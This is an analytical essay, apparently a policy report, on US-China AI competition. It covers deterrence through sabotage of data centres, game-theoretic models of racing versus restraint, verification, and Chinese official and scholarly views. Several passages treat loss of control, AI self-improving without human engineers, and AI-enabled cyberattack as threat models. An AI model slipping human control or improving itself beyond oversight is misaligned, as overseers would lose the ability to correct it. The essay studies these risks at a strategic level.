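Defending against all this would be very hard. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it. Developers would also find it hard to keep out spies, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies and expelling them would cripple the work. A government that understood this would not attempt a monopoly, because it would expect to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing an existing situation and that they are not recommending attacks.

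The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate, and its enemy knows this, but sabotage of an AI project has to succeed before the project does. In the paper's own scenario, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times and set to work designing its successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. If Chinese leaders then needed two months to confirm the reports and agree on a response, the project would meanwhile make what used to be 20 months of progress.

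Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. The paper favors covert cyberattacks because AI training is unpredictable, so a failure caused by sabotage may look like an ordinary one. But a developer who blames a software bug will fix it and carry on. The threat deters only if governments know that their rivals are able and willing to act, and demonstrating this publicly could start the conflict that the threat is supposed to prevent.

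*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes that rivals agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities and let each other inspect destabilising projects. It suggests that an AI inspector could one day examine a facility and protect its secrets by reporting only whether it was breaking the rules. These proposals resemble arms control, but the paper dismisses a voluntary halt to AI development as unworkable because nobody could verify it. It argues that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspection.

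The same tenfold speed-up is the strongest argument against the Asia Society's point about the shrinking gap. A country that began automated research three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival started. But if the rival then moved just as fast, it would remain three calendar months behind. The leader would gain lasting dominance only if it did something decisive in those three months, such as disabling the other country's computers.

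The paper gives no date for superintelligence and argues that AGI is a poor threshold for policy. A system might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, so there may never be a clear moment when AGI arrives. The paper proposes watching instead for three abilities: advanced cyberattack, expert virology, and AI research without human involvement. The first has already appeared, and it worried both governments without their having to decide whether a model was AGI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose at high levels in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, because of the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

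The authors are most alarmed by how much danger a race could lead officials to accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The authors fear that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate a more than one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI.

### A contest with no finish line

Jake Sullivan was national security adviser throughout the Biden administration and helped design its chip controls. In his essays since leaving office, he has argued for staying ahead of China without assuming that AGI is near. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) advise governments to plan for several possible futures instead of betting on one.

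*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* opens with three disagreements that it says lie behind the American debate. Some people expect superintelligence, while others expect slower and more uneven gains. Some think rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. People also disagree about whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier. The first disagreement is at least partly about imminence, and the second is about dominance. Amodei and Pottinger's case depends on superintelligence arriving and on breakthroughs being hard to copy, since a lead in ordinary software would not decide much and a lead that China could copy in three months would not last.

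In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in the May/June issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan (2026) calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive". He thinks that while Americans concentrated on breakthroughs, China competed for and gained control of things that other economies need, such as processed rare earths and batteries. China makes more than 70 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. It has already cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets during trade disputes, and an American lead in AI models would not replace the magnets that drone motors need.

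Sullivan recommends that the United States seek lasting advantages by rebuilding its industry, adopting new military technology faster, persuading other countries to use American digital systems, and seeking a stable relationship with China. He calls that relationship a core part of the strategy. He warns that competition without regard for risk could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control of AI. He says the Biden administration sought the 2024 statement with Xi on nuclear weapons because of that danger.

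Sullivan still defends chip controls and calls relaxing them a voluntary surrender of one of America's most decisive advantages. Critics say the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. He answers that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it before Washington acted. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may well have sped it up.

Sullivan also thinks that a stronger United States would have more leverage to secure agreements on risk. This is plausible if China wants something in return, such as access to technology. But China could also decide to wait to negotiate until it is stronger, and both governments could use the same reasoning to put off talks indefinitely. Sullivan was more optimistic on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He summed up Biden's approach as "compete like hell" while working hard to keep the competition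 from becoming a conflict, and said he thought that approach could survive even the arrival of very powerful AI.

Kahl has moved in a similar direction. He titled an earlier essay, addressed to the incoming Trump administration, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*. In July 2025 he and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published "The Real AI Race" in *Foreign Affairs*. Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the two countries are in at least five races, including races to innovate, to use AI in their security services and economies, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. In January 2026, Kahl rejected the Trump administration's picture of a contest with a single winner in *The Myth of the AI Race*, also in *Foreign Affairs*. According to its subtitle, neither country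 "can achieve true tech dominance".

Kahl still cares which country is ahead and counts computing power as a major American advantage, but he has changed his view of what the leader stands to gain. The word "primacy" suggests a position that one country can hold, whereas the newer essay describes a rivalry that neither country can end by winning.

People close to the Republican party have also turned to who uses American AI. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, co-founded the consultancy American Global Strategies. Its paper *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* calls for winning "the race for global adoption" on price and quantity as well as performance. It warns that China is closing the gap in every relevant technology and giving away its language models. A country can lose that race even if it builds AGI first, because a government in Africa or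 South America may prefer a free model that is good enough.

### The case for limits

Other Americans start from the danger both countries face. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had been an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton. They wanted Biden and Xi to begin with a private conversation about the risks of AI and what each country was doing about them. A group of scientists and other experts from both countries would then advise the two leaders. In the longer term, Kissinger and Allison envisioned an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

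They did not think nuclear arms control offered a ready-made plan for AI. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing AI. The main lesson they took from the nuclear age was that the two leading powers should start talking before a catastrophe forced them to. John Allen had made much the same point about AI-enabled weapons in 2020.

Starting with two countries has a practical advantage. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that useful nuclear norms had emerged between two powers before they spread to others. He and his colleagues hoped the same would happen with AI. But other countries may resent rules they had no part in writing, and companies elsewhere may ignore them.

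Kissinger and Allison's proposal has made little headway. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would directly address only the second race, though each government could impose the agreed limits on its own companies.

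Kahl sees a narrower reason to cooperate. The last of the five races he and Mitre list is the race to the bottom, in which each side neglects safety to keep up with the other. Neither country gains by winning it, so both have an interest in keeping control of systems that approach the AGI threshold, wherever they are built. His proposals for military AI rest on similar reasoning. This kind of cooperation is easier to accept in Washington than a general freeze because both countries can keep competing in the other four races.

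In July 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to new government talks on AI, former American officials argued that the talks would serve the national interest even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told Chow that dialogue was a form of "self-preservation". She said Americans could learn from Chinese officials where China was going with AI, what had worked and what had failed. Without such contact, they would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

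Her argument may persuade Americans who distrust China, because it does not depend on Chinese goodwill. But Chinese officials can read it too. If they conclude that the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will probably say less, which would make the talks less useful for both safety and gathering information.

### If AGI comes late

Amodei and Pottinger would have to change their argument most if AGI took another twenty years. They justified urgent controls by arguing that gains would compound over four years, and they expected China to need "years if not decades" to catch up in chips. With twenty years, China could catch up, and the United States would then have lost its advantage in chips before AGI arrived. Controls might still limit Chinese military AI in the meantime, but that would be an ordinary argument for an export restriction and would not justify treating these four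 years as decisive.

Buchanan's case would weaken less. Power stations, skilled immigrants and officials who understand AI would all be useful with or without AGI. But his best argument for chip controls was that they gave laboratories more time for safety work. Time gained in 2025 can't be saved for 2045, so laboratories would have to use it well now, on systems that might differ greatly from those that eventually proved dangerous.

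The argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues would still partly hold if AGI were long delayed, because it does not use AGI as a threshold. AI that helps a terrorist make a virus is dangerous even if it can do little else. But a long delay would weaken the threat of sabotage. The threat works best against enormous data centres that satellites can find, and they accept that AI development may one day need less computing power and be less concentrated. A government might then have to find a project hidden in a few ordinary buildings. They also say that the standoff should not last for decades, and hope for a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence once relations have improved.

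It would be good news for Sullivan if AGI arrived late. He describes his programme as work for "decades, not years", and factories, alliances and technical standards take about that long to build. If a system far beyond human ability appeared in 2028, most of the new factories would not be running yet, and the United States would have to rely on whatever understanding it had already reached with China. A late arrival would broadly be good news for Kahl too. Most of the races he describes would continue without AGI, but controlling systems near the threshold would become much less urgent.

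If nobody expected more advanced AI soon, Kissinger and Allison's case for talks would lose some of its urgency, but leaders would have more time to negotiate. They might waste that time by postponing the talks. Chu's reason for talking would hardly change, since American officials would still want to know what Chinese laboratories were doing with the AI they already had.

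## Where do the Chinese and American accounts agree, and why do they lead to different advice?

Fu and most of the American former officials agree that advanced AI is dangerous, that hostility between China and the United States adds to the danger, and that the two countries have to deal with it first. They disagree mainly about what a country gains by getting ahead. Anyone who expects a lasting advantage will think restraint helps the other side, while anyone who expects a short one will doubt that it justifies the risk to either country.

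### The accounts side by side

"Transformative AI" in the table means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it meets a given definition of AGI.

| Question | Fu | Americans who put the lead first | Americans who put limits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will transformative AI arrive? | Her essays give no date | By 2027 (Amodei and Pottinger); within a couple of years (Buchanan) | Allen gives no date; Kahl plans for systems that approach AGI |
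| What is a lead worth? | Little that lasts, because neither country can monopolise progress | An advantage that compounds (Amodei and Pottinger); better spying and time for safety work (Buchanan) | Real advantages, but not dominance (Kahl) |
| What is the main danger? | Rivals use AI against each other and the machines gain the upper hand | China overtakes the United States | Accidental escalation (Allen); a race to the bottom on safety (Kahl) |
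| Who causes it? | Mainly the United States, by blocking Chinese technology | China, if Washington lets it catch up | Both countries, by competing without limits |
| What is the remedy? | An end to the blocking, and cooperation on safety | Chip controls and secure data centres; Buchanan adds talks | Early norms (Allen); talks between the two leaders (Kissinger and Allison) |
| Are open models good or bad? | Good on balance, because people find their flaws sooner | A way for China to win users abroad (O'Brien's consultancy) | Allen does not discuss them |
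| Which history applies? | The nuclear arms race and the agreements that followed it | The tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany mastered (Buchanan and Collins) | Nuclear arms control (Kissinger and Allison); cybersecurity, where rules came too late (Allen) |

Allen, Kissinger, Allison and Kahl are closer to Fu than to Amodei and Pottinger. They want the two governments to talk early and accept some limits while competing, and Fu could agree with most of that. They differ from her over who is to blame for the bad relationship. She mainly blames American restrictions, whereas Allen describes two countries warily watching each other.

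The dominance claim has Chinese supporters too. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, quotes Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University. Hu wrote in 2016 that an army can catch up in mechanisation by buying equipment and can gradually catch up in information technology. But of AI he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Amodei and Pottinger made nearly the same argument nine years later, from the perspective of the leading country.

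Alexandr Wang has appeared on both sides. At the start of Trump's second term, he addressed a public message to the president that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That March, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, warned that a government trying to win outright would invite sabotage.

Most of these writers argue from the Cold War, but they draw on different periods of it. Fu recalls that both superpowers built weapons able to annihilate humankind while claiming that the build-up would prevent war, and that arms control came only after long negotiations. Asia Society uses the brief American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s. Amodei has written that democracies might use military superiority in AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Katzke and Futerman (2024)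 point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that such language gives Chinese and Russian leaders a clear reason to fear for their security. Comparing AI to the bomb in 1945 assumes that a lead will be short, while comparing it to 1991 assumes that the lead will be final, so the analogies cannot settle how long a lead would last.

### A small game

A simple game helps show why people who share a fear can give opposite advice. It is only an illustration, with arbitrary numbers. The United States and China each choose whether to restrain their most advanced AI work or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

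| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Washington thinks China will show restraint with probability *p*. Washington's average payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. Both states would be better off if both showed restraint, but a government that is only 60 per cent sure the other will do so will race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

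The dominance claim changes only the payoff for racing alone, which might be 6 instead of 3 if it brings a lasting advantage. Racing now earns 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, which is always 2 more than restraint earns. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Better relations don't help, because even a government that trusted the other completely would get 6 by racing and 4 by holding back.

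Now suppose that any racing, by either state, carries a probability *q* of ending in loss of control, which leaves both states at −10. A state that restrains can still suffer this if the other races. The expected payoffs become:

- Restrain: 4*p* − 10*q*(1 − *p*)
- Race: (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*p*) − 10*q*

Restraint is worthwhile if *p* is at least (1 − *q*)/(7*q*). Since *p* cannot exceed 1, this is possible only if *q* is at least 1/8.

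| Chance that racing ends in loss of control (*q*) | Confidence in the other state needed for restraint to pay (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | Restraint never pays |
| 12.5% | 100% |
| 15% | 81% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 14% |

The result depends heavily on how bad a loss of control would be. A value of −10 represents a disaster a country might survive. If the value is −100, which is perhaps nearer to what people who fear extinction have in mind, restraint can be the better choice once *q* reaches about 2 per cent.

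### Where the authors fit

Amodei and Pottinger argue for the prize of 6 and leave *q* out. Their advice follows from those two assumptions, and no confidence-building measure would change it. Persuading them would require showing that the prize is smaller or that racing is dangerous, not just assuring them that China means well.

If, as Fu claims, neither country can monopolise progress, the prize is near 3. Her remark about machines gaining the upper hand concerns *q*, and her complaint about American restrictions concerns *p*. If the prize is 3 and *q* is 25 per cent, a state needs only 26 per cent confidence in the other for restraint to be the better choice, so her appeals for cooperation make sense. But if the prize is 6 and *q* is 5 per cent, her appeals would fail even if both governments believed everything she said.

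Kahl and Sullivan mostly dispute the prize. The race to the bottom that Kahl describes also belongs under *q*, because it makes loss of control more likely. Allen, Kissinger and Allison mainly addressed *p* by proposing early talks that would show each government what the other was willing to give up. The Chinese scholars divide in the same way. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) doubts that the two countries can easily be partners in AI but says they must avoid becoming joint contributors to "systemic, or even existential, risk". Qi Haotian thinks each country is after the prize.

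Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the prize would be enormous but doubt that anyone could win it. If the threat of sabotage reduced a lone racer's payoff from 6 to 2 half the time, the average payoff would be 4, no more than that of mutual restraint.

Buchanan's view is harder to fit into the game. He hopes the leader would use its time for safety work, so racing now could lower *q* later, but the game has no second stage to represent this.

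### What an early arrival changes

The claim that AGI is imminent has no number of its own in the game, but it affects two of the others. If AGI is two years away, governments have little time to raise *p*. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been meeting since 2019 and still have no joint rules. A short deadline probably raises *q* as well, since laboratories have less time to learn how to control what they build. A higher *q* means restraint requires less confidence, but the short deadline also makes that confidence harder to build.

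*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace still beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country wins 30 per cent of the time, accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, before the shared loss. A shared loss of 1 would leave both accelerating, while a loss of 2 would make mutual restraint stable.

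In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns then matter more.

Their formula supports this only where the prize outweighs the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose the harm is larger, but moving faster earns more in the meantime because companies can sell better models sooner. Each country will then keep accelerating for those earnings if AGI is far off, but both have reason to hold back if it is close, because the catastrophe outweighs the earnings. So a belief in early AGI strengthens whatever view a person already takes of the stakes, making both Amodei and Pottinger's case for racing and the scientists' case for red lines more urgent.

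### What other models add

Katzke and Futerman accept the dominance claim for the sake of argument and try to show that it counts against seeking dominance. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could overcome a nuclear deterrent and improved so quickly that rivals could not keep up. But a rival facing that prospect might attack first, and engineers are most likely to lose control of a system when it is improving very quickly. A system that powerful would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

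They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. (Their table swaps the last two values, but the argument needs them in this order.) Restraint is then the better choice if the other state is more than about 11 per cent likely to restrain itself. This threshold is low mainly because the example values mutual restraint at 10, which already assumes that racing is terrible.

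They also give an example in which a rational state races anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards that outcome as just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. Many officials in Washington probably see the problem in much the same way, and a general warning about extinction does not address their reasoning.

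Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent chance that racing ends in catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before states would pause. They find two thresholds for equally matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little technical uncertainty. Both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If the winner's advantage falls by 30 per cent, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so Kahl's doubts about dominance support the case for limits.

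Their model can also produce an outcome that the small game cannot, in which a state that is well ahead pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the state behind races to overtake it. Americans who worry about restraint have something like this in mind, since they think the United States is ahead.

The 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler rule, that restraint can be stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Neither this threshold nor the 1/8 in the small game depends on how much a country would suffer by losing the race. The payoff of 0 for restraining alone affects how much confidence a government needs, but not whether an agreement could hold.

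The payoffs in these models are assumptions rather than measurements, and the conclusions follow from them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential risks that accumulate. That agreement shows the logic is sound, but it does not show whether the risk is 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

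Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that governments see the risk as growing, including Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But governments can also become less worried about a danger. Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

The small game has further limits:

- It has two players. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.
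- It has one round. Real governments can watch each other and respond, so a state that expects to be punished later has a reason to keep its word now.
- It treats each state as one person. An American president faces an election every four years, and the companies that build AI have interests of their own. Katzke and Futerman's point about domestic power means that a prize for a government may be a loss for its citizens.
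- It has no verification. Each state guesses at *p*, and nothing in the game lets it check.

### How each side lowers the other's confidence

Research on the security dilemma helps explain why *p* may be low even if neither state is aggressive. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that such dilemmas are worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits this description because software that finds flaws in a network can help both its defenders and an attacker.

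The study of 140 Chinese articles shows how Chinese specialists see American plans. Interest in military AI was slight until 2015, then rose quickly after the Pentagon announced a strategy to keep its technological edge and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat top players at the board game Go. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Most of the writers want China to catch up, and few discuss overtaking the United States. Fear on both sides could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to the study. The sample leaves out secret documents, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in the technology, so the study is better evidence of anxiety among specialists than of government policy.

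Official American language adds to that anxiety. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He has since said that whoever wins AI wins. Xiao (2026) complains in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of winning now dominates many policy discussions in the United States.

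China may not be racing to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and think China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They add that the United States hardly acts as if it were committed to a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips. They worry that China will start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

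There is some evidence against them. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In August 2026, China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* cited the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as support for the view that China is no longer merely catching up. Neither proves that Beijing has decided to race, because a company can aim for superintelligence without its government sharing that goal, and a country can build excellent models without aiming for superintelligence. But an American official estimating *p* cannot ignore this evidence.

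### Restraint that nobody can check

Fu asks for restraint but does not explain how either country would know whether the other was keeping its promise. This is a serious gap, because if both promise to hold back and one cheats, the cheater takes the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence on these grounds, saying that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

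One reply is that a cheater also risks losing control. If *q* is 25 per cent, a state that expects the other to show restraint earns 4 by keeping its promise and only 2 by breaking it. But this deters cheating only if both governments believe the risk is high enough. A government that privately puts *q* at 5 per cent would expect to earn 5.2 by cheating, and it could still publicly support safety. Fu's essays offer little evidence of Beijing's estimate, because they give her own opinion. According to the forum post, Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but its author admits that the remark is hard to interpret.

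A second reply is that inspection can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose the prize is 6, there is no risk of losing control, and an inspector who catches a cheat does so in time for the other state to start racing too. Cheating then brings no net gain if the inspector catches it at least half the time. If the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, catching cheats 11 per cent of the time is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be for both states, the less certainty each needs that the other is complying.

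They also think inspectors could find a superintelligence project fairly easily, because it would need enormous data centres and would be distinct from ordinary civilian AI. The second reason looks weak in 2026. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI systems. If companies use the same agents for products and for research, an inspector who finds a huge data centre will find it hard to tell which it is for. Better algorithms may also let developers use much less hardware, which Katzke and Futerman concede would make control harder.

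States can also reduce the harm they would suffer if the other side cheated. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to become more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country can build such defences without anyone's agreement. In the first version of the game, if better defences raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint would become the better choice once a state's confidence that the other would also restrain itself passed one half, instead of two thirds.

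Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, avoids the problem of cheating by asking neither country to promise to give anything up. He wants each to make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two to share warnings and some testing methods. As an example of what to share, he suggests a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, which a country would want even an adversary to use.

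Sheehan does not think the two sides need to trust each other's intentions. He argues that in a long technical discussion, each side can often tell whether the other has thought hard about a risk, which is useful to know. He accepts that serious thought does not guarantee action. His approach also would not stop a race, since both countries would keep building more powerful systems. The objection about cheating is therefore much stronger against a broad promise to hold back advanced AI than against the exchange of safety methods. Fu's appeals cover both, and her case would be better if she separated them.

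### A lead that may be short or useless

The prize Amodei and Pottinger describe is valuable only if the leader can keep it or use it in time. Asia Society's estimate that the gap between the two countries is shrinking is a problem for their argument, and espionage could shrink the gap further. Katzke and Futerman argue that China will keep up if it can steal American work, but may be frightened enough to attack if it can't.

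A country that kept its lead would still have to turn it into power over a nuclear-armed rival. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile shield. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome.

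Rendall and colleagues argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to get well ahead in AI, use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that his plan assumes China would not go to war first, and would then either give in to American pressure or be disarmed with acceptable losses. They also doubt that the current US administration would use any of its lead to work on safety.

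Defenders of racing have two good answers. First, if AI sped up research as much as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, even a three-month lead could be decisive. Second, people cannot predict what a superintelligence could do, so Fearon's confidence in countermeasures rests on a forecast as uncertain as any other. A government that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of losing its deterrent will find that risk hard to ignore.

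The other answer is that racing can be worthwhile without dominance. In the game without *q*, racing is the better choice whenever the lone racer's payoff is above 4, so a useful edge in spying or cyber defence might be enough. The two countries might therefore still race even if Kahl is right that neither can dominate. But when the payoff is smaller, a lower risk is enough to outweigh it. If the lone racer's payoff is 5, a 7 per cent chance of losing control makes mutual restraint stable again, compared with 12.5 per cent for a payoff of 6.

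## Do the essays reflect how the Chinese state and military approach AI?

Fu's essays reflect what the Chinese government says about military AI, but they reveal little about what its armed forces are trying to buy. In papers for the United Nations, Beijing has repeatedly called for human control of weapons. Meanwhile, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked companies for thousands of AI-related products, including tools for finding targets, advising commanders and faking videos. These requests do not prove that Fu or her government is insincere, because a state can seek a technology while fearing its effects.

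### How independent Fu is

Fu's centre, CISS, carries out research for government ministries, including those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, and hopes to contribute to policy, according to a note at the end of the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The centre could lose work and access if Fu, its founder, openly attacked official policy, although a ministry that commissions a report does not necessarily influence an essay in *Noema*.

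Her agreement with Beijing is therefore weak evidence of what she thinks, since she would probably support official policy in public whatever her private opinion. It is more useful to look at where she goes beyond it. Two official texts on military AI make a good comparison: China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which Beijing submitted to the UN. Fu makes several points that appear in neither:

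- The militarisation of AI is all but inevitable.
- Existing AI may be unable to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.
- AI-enabled weapons should not attack certain civilian sites, such as nuclear power plants and large dams.
- Weapons could be graded on five named levels of autonomy. (The 2022 paper mentions "different degrees" of autonomy but lists no levels.)
- The United States is mainly to blame for the lack of cooperation. (Neither official paper names the United States, although the 2025 one appeals to "major countries" in particular.)

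Only her doubt about targeting fits poorly with official policy, because China assumes in the 2022 paper that some highly autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war. On the other points, she adds detail or says openly what the diplomats imply.

The Chinese government had also warned about losing control of AI before Fu warned about machines gaining the upper hand. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. Fu told the Kissinger story in Paris 19 months later. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes Zhang's speech.

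She does not discuss Chinese weapons programmes or name any military use of AI that China would give up. An American official who relied only on her essays would not know what the Chinese army wanted AI for.

### Scholars and officials on AGI

Lu Chuanying, an academic at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He writes that the United States treats AGI as the goal and relies on a few large companies to reach it by building better models, while China builds computing networks, opens factories and public services to AI, and spreads the technology through the economy.

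Lu sees drawbacks in both approaches. The American one could leave the United States stuck if its chosen technology stops improving. He thinks the Chinese one is more stable but harder to coordinate, and that nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. He calls AGI a strategic asset and does not claim that China has rejected it. He thinks that China, as part of its industrial policy, is developing the abilities AGI would require.

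The Chinese documents are also hard to interpret because the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A plan to promote it might refer to a machine that matches human intelligence or to software that works in many industries. Analysts have reached opposite conclusions because of this ambiguity, as the translator of Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, explains in an introduction. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argued that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator objects that most of his evidence fits the general-purpose meaning better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top, but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

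The government's August 2025 "AI+" plan supports Lu's view, since its main targets are 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That gap gives China a practical reason to emphasise adoption, whatever its leaders think about AGI. They might emphasise it less if they had more chips.

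Chinese academics are blunter than the government about superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. According to MIRI, he later said a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. He also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments.

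Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who advises CISS, used milder language in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he warned that AI might keep improving itself without human engineers. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said, in Pekingnology's translation. Like Fu, he also defended his government. He praised Xi Jinping's foresight and saw little reason to expect more from the United States.

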